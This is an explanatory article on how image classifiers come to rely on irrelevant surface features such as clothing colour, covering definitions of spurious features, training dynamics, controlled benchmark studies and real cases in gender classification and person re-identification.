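# Irrelevant surface features such as clothing colour in AI image classifiers, and how people detect and describe them

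## What makes a feature irrelevant to a classification

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "snowboard", "coat" or "bird". Developers collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes out the rule it follows. That rule can depend on anything in the photographs that tends to occur with the label, including things most people would consider irrelevant, such as the pasture under a cow, the fingers around a sticking plaster or the colour of somebody's jacket. Researchers usually call these spurious features. A classifier's dependence on one can stay hidden as long as new pictures resemble the old ones. Finding it often takes a person who examines evidence about the model and judges that something there should not matter, which requires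 some idea of what should.

An image classifier's input is an array of numbers. In a teaching example from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025), an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel gives 3,072 numbers, which the classifier turns into ten scores, one for each class. The highest score decides the label. Colour values are therefore in the input, but concepts such as "jacket" and "snowboard" are not, and the network has to build them up through successive layers of arithmetic.

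A visual feature is an object, part of an object, or outward property that a person could point out in the picture. Outward properties such as colour, pattern and texture are called surface features. Engineers also speak of neural features, which are the activations of single units in the layer just before the output. A heatmap is a coloured overlay on the picture that marks the regions an explanation method scores as important to the output or to one neural feature, usually with red for the highest scores.

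People who read heatmaps tend to say, figuratively, that the model "pays attention" to the red patch, but "attention" is also a technical term. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the heatmaps in *Attention IoU* "attention maps", although they compute them from a ResNet-18, a type of network that has no attention weights. Attention weights are part of transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. At every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others, and those weights are the attention. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses "attention map" strictly, for a picture of the last layer's weights between the patches and an extra "class token" that represents the whole image.

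A high attention weight is poor evidence that a patch mattered to the classification. Successive layers mix the tokens, and some connections bypass the attention step, so *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps only as qualitative pictures. Transformers also put excessive attention on a few tokens in uninformative areas of the image, according to work reviewed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). A patch of blank snow could therefore have a large weight for reasons unrelated to snowboards. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes a method that traces relevance back through the whole transformer and outperformed maps built from attention alone.

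### A snowboard and a red jacket

Suppose a developer building a classifier to recognise snowboards gathers 1,000 photographs, half of them from the archive of a snowboard school where nearly everyone wears a red jacket.

| Source | Photos | With a snowboard | With a red jacket | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School archive | 500 | 400 | 450 | 360 |
| Elsewhere | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 500 | 365 |

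A red jacket appears in 81% of the 450 snowboard photographs. Labelling every picture with a red jacket "snowboard" and every other picture "no snowboard" would be correct for 780 of the 1,000 pictures, without using any snowboard pixels.

Something similar happens with real data, though the cue is the presence of a person rather than the colour of clothing. In the training set of COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 1,146 images of a snowboard with a person and 22 of a snowboard without one. They were reproducing *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), in which a standard classifier had an average precision of 73.0 for snowboards with a person and 2.1 for snowboards without one. Average precision measures, out of 100, how well the classifier ranks pictures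 containing the object above the rest. The gap somewhat overstates the effect, because average precision drops when the object is rare, and the test set had only 11 pictures of a snowboard without a person against almost 40,000 pictures with no snowboard. A more reliable measure is the classifier's average probability for "snowboard" with a person present divided by its average without one. This ratio was 2.86 for Singh and colleagues and 2.40 when Kim and colleagues trained their own model.

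### Definition and removal

One reason to call the jacket irrelevant, even though it predicts the label well, is that it isn't part of the definition of a snowboard. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022), a study in which crowd workers judged what a classifier was using, calls a feature core if it is "always a part of the object definition" and spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but isn't part of it. Fingers are spurious for "band aid", food for "plate", and flowers for "butterfly". By the same reasoning, the board's outline and bindings are core for "snowboard", and the jacket is spurious.

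Another answer is that a feature is irrelevant if the label still holds after the feature is removed. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) considers the reverse question of how an image would have to change before a human no longer labelled it a cat. Cutting out the cat would change the label, but swapping the background would not. The removal test looks more objective than arguing about definitions, because one can picture the change or even carry it out.

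In their first user studies, Singla and Feizi told workers that a spurious attribute was one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked "limbs" as spurious for the class "dog", which was correct under that definition because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. An animal has many recognisable parts, and almost any one of them can be removed without changing the label, so testing them one at a time would make nearly all of the dog irrelevant. The definition is too broad because a part can belong to an object without being necessary for recognising it.

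The researchers therefore changed the wording to ask whether the attribute was part of the relevant object definition, which makes limbs core features. Under the new wording, all five workers who saw a heatmap on a barn spider's legs answered that the legs belonged to the main object. But somebody still has to supply the definition, and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, complain that "relevant" remains undefined. The word "always" in the published definition is also too strong if taken literally, since some dogs have three legs.

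Removing or changing a feature can still show whether a classifier relies on it, which is a separate question from whether the feature is relevant to the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) distinguishes how the true label behaves when part of the input changes from how the predicted label behaves. If a snowboarder's jacket is changed to blue, the photograph still shows a snowboard, so the jacket's colour is irrelevant to the label. If the classifier's output changes, the model relies on the colour. Terminology in the field blurs this distinction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) allows a correlation to be spurious in the data alone and calls it a "shortcut" once a model uses it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a correlated feature becomes spurious only when a classifier picks it up, and harmful only if it can trigger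 the class with no such object in the picture, as when a classifier labels bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird".

### A common cause

The remaining test, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, concerns where the correlation comes from. Two events A and B are positively correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, when p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). Reichenbach held that if neither causes the other, they share an earlier cause C, and that once we know whether C occurred, knowing whether A occurred doesn't help us predict B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a falling barometer and a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, and if the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely when the barometer is broken.

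The invented photographs show the same pattern. The source of the photograph accounts for the entire correlation between snowboards and red jackets. Over the whole collection, the two appear together in 36.5% of pictures, compared with the 22.5% (45% × 50%) expected by chance. Within the school archive, 80% of pictures contain a snowboard, both among those with a red jacket and among those without. Among pictures from elsewhere, the figure is 10% for both groups.

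Singla and Feizi formalize their definitions with a graph from Khani and Liang's *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020). One arrow runs from the core features to the label and another from the core features to the spurious feature, so the label and the spurious feature are independent given the core features. This graph fits the jacket example poorly, because the shape of a snowboard does not make anyone dress in red. The graph in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) is a closer match, because in it an unobserved third factor, here the school, produces both the nuisance feature and the label. Selection could also create the correlation without the school, for example if a picture editor discarded every snowboarder who did not stand out against the snow. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their graph may leave out other confounding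 factors in practice.

The cause test is the most principled of the three and probably the least used. It requires knowing how the photographs came about, which is rarely clear from the photographs themselves. Among 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations, Bell and Wang found 12 that relied on a causal definition. Far more used a definition based on whether the correlation holds on new data (126) or is relevant to the task (104).

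### Uniforms, coats and birds

All three tests agree about the snowboard, but they give different results for a lifeguard's red uniform. Clothing is not part of a person, so a strict reader of the definition would call the uniform spurious. The removal test gives no clear answer, because a person without the uniform is still a lifeguard but nobody could tell that from the photograph. There is no common cause, since the job is the reason for the uniform. Whether the uniform is relevant depends on what the software is for. If the software counts lifeguards on duty at one beach, the red uniform may be the best evidence in the picture. Software meant for many beaches, some of which issue yellow uniforms, could sensibly use the uniform but should not depend on its being red.

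If an image shows a red coat and the label is "coat", the garment is the object and only its colour is irrelevant. A definition in terms of parts doesn't fit this case well, because a colour is not a part. A rater who sees a heatmap spread over the coat will correctly answer that the highlighted region is the main object, even though the model may be responding to red. Serianni and colleagues state this limitation for their own maps, which show location but not shape, colour or texture. The removal test works better than the definition here, provided one removes only the colour, since a blue coat is still a coat. If the label were "red coat", the colour would be a core feature.

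Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the class. Plumage colour is irrelevant to "bird", but red plumage is one of the first things a birdwatcher would mention about a northern cardinal, even though the females are mostly brown. This correlation comes from the biology of the species, so it would still hold if someone else took the photographs.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the label, which in turn depends on the categories someone chose. Bell and Wang illustrate this with a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in which a person holds up a freshly caught fish. The photograph is labelled "tench". Only the fish's pixels count as relevant, and only because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include neither "angler" nor "person", though they do include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon". If the label were "angler", the person would be the object, and the fish and the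 clothing might both be fair evidence.

An irrelevant correlation can still be useful for prediction. Night-time brightness and the height of the tides vary together because both follow the phase of the moon, and Bell and Wang note that one could predict the tides from the brightness reasonably well. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, confusingly defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. The red jacket is highly predictive in the collected photographs, so this definition can cover it only if "predictive" means predictive in general.

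Khani and Liang show that a spurious feature can improve a model even when it adds no information. Suppose two core features, z₁ and z₂, determine the target, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, that is a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, it is a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, and because s contains αz₂, the model now gives z₂ an implicit weight of α. Compared with a weight of 0, this is closer to the true weight of 2 if α is 1.5, but further from it if α is −1. In their experiments on detecting lipstick in celebrity photographs, removing the spurious feature, earrings, lowered average accuracy.

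A developer may therefore have a reason to keep a cue that fails every test of relevance, at least while the pictures come from the same places. The crude jacket rule is right 78% of the time on the mix of pictures it came from. If the school switched to blue jackets, the rule would find only 5 of the 450 snowboards.

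## How clothing colour becomes a cue during training

The rule that a red jacket means a snowboard gives the right answer for 780 of the 1,000 invented photographs, and training can push a network towards that rule from the first step.

### The first steps of training

For each photograph, the network outputs a probability that the label is "snowboard". The loss for that photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training procedure calculates how the average loss depends on each of the network's internal numbers, called weights. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps thousands of times.

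Each photograph pushes the network's score by an amount equal to the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Suppose one weight multiplies a signal for "red jacket present", and the untrained network predicts a probability of 0.5 for every photograph. The 365 photographs with a red jacket and a snowboard each push this weight up by 0.5, and the 135 with a red jacket but no snowboard each push it down by 0.5. The net push is 115 upwards, so after a single step a red jacket raises the snowboard score.

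A signal for "snowboard present" would receive a net push of 225, nearly twice as much, because it occurs in all 450 snowboard photographs and in no others. But an untrained network has no such signal, and building one takes several layers that detect edges, join them into an outline and recognise boards that are far away, seen from the side or half buried in snow. A single layer can detect redness by comparing each pixel's red, green and blue values. Telling a red jacket from a red ski lift takes more than that, but redness alone is a good enough cue for the first few training steps.

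### Coloured Fashion-MNIST

Researchers can rarely calculate from real photographs how much a classifier should rely on colour. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy on a data set they built to make this calculation possible. They started from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The task is to tell footwear (sandals, sneakers and ankle boots) from clothing (T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts). They flipped each label with 25% probability, so a classifier that recognises every shape correctly matches the label only 75% of the time.

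They then coloured each item red or green, with red as the usual colour for the label "footwear". The colour agrees with the label, whether or not the label was flipped, in 80% of pictures in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test set. The colour belongs to the labelled item itself, as it does with the red coat but not with the jacket of someone holding a snowboard.

Log-odds put the two cues on one scale. If a cue is right with probability q, the odds in favour of the label it indicates are q to 1 − q, and the natural logarithm of those odds is the weight the cue deserves. Ahuja and colleagues chose each colour from the label alone, without regard to the shape, so the two logarithms simply add:

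ln [P(footwear) / P(clothing)] = ± ln(0.75 / 0.25) ± ln(q / (1 − q))

The shape term is positive for a shoe and negative for a garment. The colour term is positive for red and negative for green. The share of pictures in which colour agrees with the label is q.

| Data | Colour agrees with label | Log-odds of colour | Log-odds of shape | Accuracy by colour | Accuracy by shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
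| Training set 1 | 80% | 1.39 | 1.10 | 80% | 75% |
| Training set 2 | 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 90% | 75% |
| Both, if equal in size | 85% | 1.73 | 1.10 | 85% | 75% |
| Test set | 10% | −2.20 | 1.10 | 10% | 75% |

For a green boot in the combined training data, shape contributes 1.10 and colour −1.73, for a total of about −0.64, which corresponds to a 65% probability that the label is "clothing". A red coat gives the same values with opposite signs. Colour outweighs shape whenever the two disagree, and when they agree, either one gives the same answer. The most accurate rule for the training data is therefore to classify by colour alone, which is right 85% of the time before the shift and 10% after it.

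Shape still helps to lower the loss. A network that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. The best use of shape alone lowers this to 0.56, colour alone to 0.42, and both together to 0.35. Adding shape to colour makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't change any of the answers.

Ahuja and colleagues trained a network in the standard way, and it scored 83.17% on the training data and 22.46% on the test set. The same method scored about 75% on both when the pictures were uncoloured. A classifier that followed shape in 19% of the pictures where shape and colour indicate different labels, and colour in the rest, would score 83.1% and 22.4%, close to the network's results on the coloured pictures. So the network had learned something about shape, but it usually followed colour when the two conflicted.

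The classifier relied on colour even more in Coloured MNIST, an earlier data set of handwritten digits with the same label noise and colour percentages. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and standard training gave 84.88% accuracy in training and 10.45% at test. By the same arithmetic, shape decided about 1% of conflicts. Sorting ten digits into two arbitrary groups is probably harder than telling a boot from a coat, which may be why shape counted for less.

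These results are weaker evidence of a bias towards colour than they seem. With a quarter of the labels wrong, colour predicts the labels better than shape does, so any good statistical method would use it. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, shape would have log-odds of 2.94 and should decide the prediction whenever the two cues conflict, even in the training set where colour is 90% reliable. Whether a network would then follow shape depends on how it treats cues that differ in difficulty, which the log-odds don't measure.

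### A test set with the same skew

Developers normally test a classifier on photographs they set aside from the same collection. If the snowboard developer sets aside 200 of the 1,000 at random, the jacket rule will be right for about 156 of them, or 78%, as before. In Coloured Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on such a test would be about eight percentage points higher with the coloured pictures than with the grey ones, so a developer who compared the two would keep the colour.

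Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how misleading a test set can be when an irrelevant cue matches the class as often as it did in training. The cue was a texture rather than a colour. They laid one of ten textures over each photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and varied how often the texture matched the class. They then trained a simple classifier on top of seven fixed image representations and tested it on pictures with the same match rate and on pictures whose texture and object indicated different classes.

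| Texture matches class in training | Accuracy, same match rate | Accuracy, texture and object in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% |

The usual test score improves as the classifier gets worse at recognising objects. Nothing in the middle column would warn a developer.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks from scratch to test whether good early training protects them. Networks whose early training data matched texture to object only at chance level identified the object in 30.5% of conflicting pictures, against 8.8% when the texture had matched 75% of the time. The researchers then trained the networks further on data where the texture was a strong cue. One pass through those data reduced the 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. Good early training may therefore offer little protection if skewed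 photographs arrive later. A developer who adapts a carefully trained general network to the snowboard school's archive could make the red jacket a cue again within one pass, though a texture spread over the entire picture is more conspicuous than a jacket.

### Colour on equal terms with shape

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested whether networks favour colour when it predicts the label no better than other cues. They trained networks on DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background, with colour, shape, scale and orientation varying together so that any one of them gave the right answer. They then tested each network on images that mixed the cues in all combinations to see which one it had learned.

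All three types of network the researchers trained relied on colour far more than on any other cue. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer used colour almost exclusively, so their accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, the same as guessing among three classes. A ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, scale became the dominant one. They think the networks favoured colour because it has the shortest description, and because many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one. However, the images showed flat colours on black, which are about as easy to learn as colours can be. Clothing colour in photographs is harder to learn because shadows, folds and lighting change it, so a red jacket can look orange at sunset.

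*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of features that earlier work had often treated as one. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The main experiments used artificial data with two features. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. The other was less predictive, but the researchers made it more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. They compared each network's reliance on the two features with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, and called the network's excess reliance on the less predictive feature "shortcut bias".

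Networks relied more on the less predictive feature when it was sufficiently more available than the other. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks, whose units only multiply inputs by weights and add the results, had relatively little bias, and adding the nonlinear units that practical networks use increased it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for a network with one layer of ReLU units, which are nonlinear units that output zero for any negative input. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. At 90% predictivity μ is 1.28, and at 85% it is 1.04. The network would therefore become more sensitive to an 85% cue than to a 90% cue once the 85% cue was about 24% more available. The derivation assumes an extremely wide network and data with little spread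 within each class, and it approximates the formula for the ReLU units, so it predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers a larger area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape even when it was less predictive. A jacket usually covers more pixels than the edge of a snowboard, so this effect would favour the jacket even if it weren't red.

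Their result closest to the clothing example comes from Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell further than it would for the statistically best classifier. Removing the background's colour raised that accuracy. This shows that colour can make an irrelevant region easier for a classifier to exploit, although the experiment tested backgrounds rather than clothing.

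Availability is harder to measure in natural pictures than in artificial data. For Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues inferred it from the part of the model's reliance on a cue that predictivity could not explain, so using availability to explain that reliance is nearly circular. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calculates an availability score from a mathematical approximation of the network, but that score rises when the cue becomes more strongly correlated with the label. Availability and predictivity may be separable only where an experimenter controls both.

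*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares networks' use of easy cues to speakers' tendency to shorten "airplane" to "plane". How easy a word is to say depends on the speaker's anatomy and previous language experience as well as the word's length. The comparison suggests that colour need not be the easy cue for every network and dataset.

### Simplicity at the cost of accuracy

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure how "easy" a feature is by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes with it. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. In their example of white swans and bears, a classifier that uses only colour needs little more than one straight cut and fails mainly on polar bears. Using shape requires a more complicated boundary but could be almost perfect.

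In one experiment, researchers stacked two pictures to make each image. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks all reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test examples did not change their accuracy, but when the researchers shuffled the digits, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. The networks could have learned to use the photographs, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

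In another experiment, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while several complex features each allowed 100%. The networks reached about 95% and did not use the complex features at all, although the same networks learned them when the simple one was removed. A search over training settings such as step size did not help. This result is stronger than those from Coloured Fashion-MNIST, because relying on the easy cue made the networks less accurate even on new data of the same kind.

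*TextCAM* (2025) describes a classifier trained to name shapes from pictures in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow. On 300 pictures with the same colour bias, deleting the directions in the network's internal representation that encoded colour raised accuracy from 87.67% to 95.33%, so the colour cue had been lowering accuracy even where colour usually matched shape.

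It is uncertain how far this carries over to photographs. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious features in real collections are simple. Their 95% experiment used small networks on lists of 50 numbers. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such work tends to use partly artificial data because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

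Coloured digits also exaggerate colour's share of the variation between pictures. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that colour accounts for 25.43% of this variation in a version of Coloured MNIST, and argues that networks first learn whatever varies most. The colour of one jacket on a ski slope must account for far less, because the sky, trees and camera angle also change between pictures.

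### What happens to the harder cue

A network that has learned to use the jacket as a cue could also learn to use the board, depending on how much error remains. The best prediction from the jacket alone is a 73% probability of a snowboard when a red jacket is present and 17% otherwise. With those predictions, an image of a snowboarder in red pushes the score up by 0.27, down from 0.5 at the start of training. Over the whole collection, the total push towards learning the board falls from 225 to 169.

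The drop is modest because the invented collection has 220 exceptions to the jacket rule. If the jacket matched the label 99% of the time in a collection of 500 snowboard pictures and 500 others, the push would fall from 250 to about 10. The board's shape would be as informative as before, but training would barely push the classifier to learn it.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", after the gradient, the signal that adjusts a network's weights during training. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) later defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They proved that, in a very wide network that behaves almost linearly and separates two classes, this happens when two features differ in strength and occur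 together in the same examples.

A small change in the training data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. In one demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved bands of points in a plane. When the bands overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. It ignored the vertical axis once the bands were just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not change this.

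Pezeshki and colleagues recall a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can get every position right by finding the arrow. They think the harm comes from the network never learning chess, and that learning about the arrows as well would do little damage. By the same reasoning, a classifier that had learned to recognise both snowboards and red jackets might still identify a snowboarder in blue, provided it gave more weight to the board.

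Starvation can also be useful when the dominant cue still holds in new pictures, because a network that doesn't use weaker cues is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest this is one reason very large networks generalise as well as they do.

### Exceptions in large networks

The 85 snowboard pictures without a red jacket are exceptions to the jacket rule. A small network can lower its loss on them only by learning a better rule. A large network can memorise each one by a detail such as a particular tree or cloud, and keep the jacket rule.

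Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, observed this with celebrity portraits. The networks had to classify people as blond or not blond, so hair colour was the feature to recognise and gender was the irrelevant cue. Blond men were rare. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in the loss and trained networks of increasing width. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new pictures in its worst group. The widest networks made no errors in training but misclassified more than 60% of new pictures in that group, even though their average accuracy was better.

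Sagawa and colleagues explain this by proposing that large networks tend to memorise as few examples as possible. In Coloured Fashion-MNIST, following colour leaves 15 exceptions in every 100 pictures and following shape leaves 25, so a network that follows colour has fewer exceptions to memorise. In the snowboard photographs, however, the jacket rule leaves 220 exceptions and a perfect board detector leaves none. By this explanation, a network would favour the jacket only if the board were hard to make out in more than 220 pictures.

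Memorising probably also explains an unexpectedly high training accuracy on Coloured MNIST. The network that Pezeshki and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A network using only colour and digit shape can reach at most 85% in training, so this one must have fitted some individual pictures.

Increasing a model's size does harm only under certain conditions. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did better on the worst group once all groups were equally common, and the harm also disappeared when the irrelevant cue was too noisy. Without the extra weight on rare groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so using a small network does not protect that group in ordinary training. Their proof covers a linear model in which at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples fit the irrelevant cue, a far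 more extreme skew than in the portraits.

### Photographs in which shape wins

Removing colour does not severely reduce the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, so colour is not always the easiest cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 broad categories and measured how much of its accuracy a classifier kept.

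| What the researchers changed | ResNet-50, standard training | People |
|---|---|---|
| Colour removed (greyscale) | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| Texture smoothed | 79.5% | 97.9% |
| Local shape broken up by shuffling small squares | 27.6% | 76.3% |

The title refers to a 2019 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave pictures the shape of one object and the texture of another, and networks mostly classified the pictures by texture. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture also covered the background, and that what was treated as texture included colour and bits of outline. A network may also favour one cue when two are made to conflict without depending on that cue in ordinary photographs. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using redesigned test pictures, on which a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on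 the older test.

The results probably differ from those on DSprites because colour predicts the label less well in ImageNet. Scimeca and colleagues made colour predict the label perfectly. In ImageNet, cars and most other manufactured things come in every colour, so colour is of little use even though it is easily available. Colour matters more where it predicts the label better. Burgert and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale substantially reduced performance on most of the medical collections they tested, where colour often has diagnostic value, and notably reduced it on aerial photographs.

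Their figures for ordinary photographs are averages over many kinds of object, and they chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 was already confident about them. A classifier could keep 92.4% of its accuracy in greyscale and still depend on a red jacket to recognise snowboards, since one class among a thousand would barely change the average.

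## Classifiers found to rely on clothing or colour

Researchers have found reliance on clothing mostly in software that classifies, matches or judges people, whose clothes take up much of the picture. Their experiments altered anything from the average colour of a whole photograph to a person's entire outfit, and few tested the colour of a garment on its own.

### Nurses, doctors and minibuses

The 2017 paper *Grad-CAM*, by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues, tested a new heatmap method on a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. In the training photographs, which came from an image search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on faces and hairstyles, and it mistook a female doctor for a nurse. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set. Accuracy on a gender-balanced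 test set rose from 82% to 90%, and the example heatmaps highlighted short sleeves, a white coat and a stethoscope instead.

Clothing was the better cue in this case, since a white coat has more to do with being a doctor than a hairstyle does. The heatmaps covered whole garments, so they can't show whether the coat's colour or its shape mattered.

A year earlier, in *Colorful Image Colorization*, Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros had trained a network to add plausible colours to greyscale photographs, which altered the colour of objects but not their shape. They gave the results to an existing ImageNet classifier, which labelled minibuses as school buses when the network had tinted them yellow. This is evidence that the classifier relied on the colour of the object itself, as in the red coat example, and not on a bystander's clothing. American school buses are yellow, so the colour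 is reasonable evidence for that label.

### Gender cues in COCO and OpenImages

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a photograph they could hide before a classifier could no longer predict whether the person in it was labelled male or female. The labels record how other people perceived the person, based on captions or annotations. The researchers oppose automated gender recognition and used the classifier only to look for "gender artifacts", their term for visual cues that correlate with the label.

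They measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random picture labelled female a higher score for "female" than a random picture labelled male. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 69.2% of the COCO pictures are labelled male, so a program that always answered "male" would be 69.2% accurate with an AUC of only 50%.

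| What the classifier received | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's exact outline masked | 79.6% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle masking the person | 70.8% |
| White rectangle on black, in the person's position | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 58.0% |

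The last classifier received only the average colour of each photograph, as three numbers. It scored 59.1% on OpenImages, a second large collection. Meister and colleagues think average colour works because many pictures labelled male show grassy sports fields, whereas many labelled female show someone up close, generally with lighter skin. A large red coat would also shift the average, but the experiment did not separate the effect of clothing from that of grass or skin. In another test, the researchers shrank the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels, which made objects and people hard to recognise. A classifier still scored 61.9% on these pictures in colour, but only 51.9% in greyscale.

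With a rectangle over the person, the AUC was 70.8% on COCO and 63.0% on OpenImages. Some of this comes from the rectangle's size, because people labelled female filled 18% of the average COCO picture and people labelled male 13%. Surrounding objects probably account for much of the rest. A simple classifier that received only a list of the objects in each COCO picture scored 75.4%. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest signs of "male", and handbags, hair driers and teddy bears of "female". A tie is clothing, but the list doesn't record its colour.

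These figures show which cues the photographs contain, but a classifier trained on whole pictures may not use all of them. The researchers trained a new classifier for each kind of masking, so each could learn only from what was left in the pictures. When the person was visible, blacking out the background lowered the AUC by only 0.7 percentage points. None of the tests isolated clothing, because the visible person also includes face, hair and skin, and even a silhouette can show long hair as well as a skirt.

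### People who change their clothes

The largest body of evidence on clothing comes from person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. A system receives one picture, the query, and ranks a gallery of other pictures by their similarity to it. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person.

In standard image collections such as Market-1501, each person wears the same clothes in every picture, so a model can often match people by their outfits alone. Whether relying on clothing is a fault depends on the use. A red coat is good evidence when a station's cameras follow somebody for ten minutes, but it may lead the police to a stranger if they look for the same person a week later.

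Researchers exposed the problem by collecting pictures of people in more than one outfit. *Person Re-identification by Contour Sketch under Moderate Clothing Change* (2020) introduced PRCC, a collection of 33,698 images of 221 people. Each person wears the same clothes in front of cameras A and B and different ones in front of camera C. LTCC, another collection, has 152 people with 2 to 14 outfits each. Researchers still use both, and *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes three standard tests. The correct gallery images show the person in the same clothes as the query image in one test, in different clothes in another, and in a mixture of the two in the third. All three tests compare whole outfits, so colour, pattern and cut change together.

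*When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced VC-Clothes, a dataset of 512 characters with up to three outfits each. The researchers rendered the characters in the video game Grand Theft Auto V to avoid the privacy problems of surveillance footage. PCB, a widely used system, had a rank-1 accuracy of 94.7% when the clothes stayed the same and 62.0% when they changed. The two tests used different pairs of cameras, so the change of scene may explain part of the fall, though the researchers attribute most of it to the clothes.

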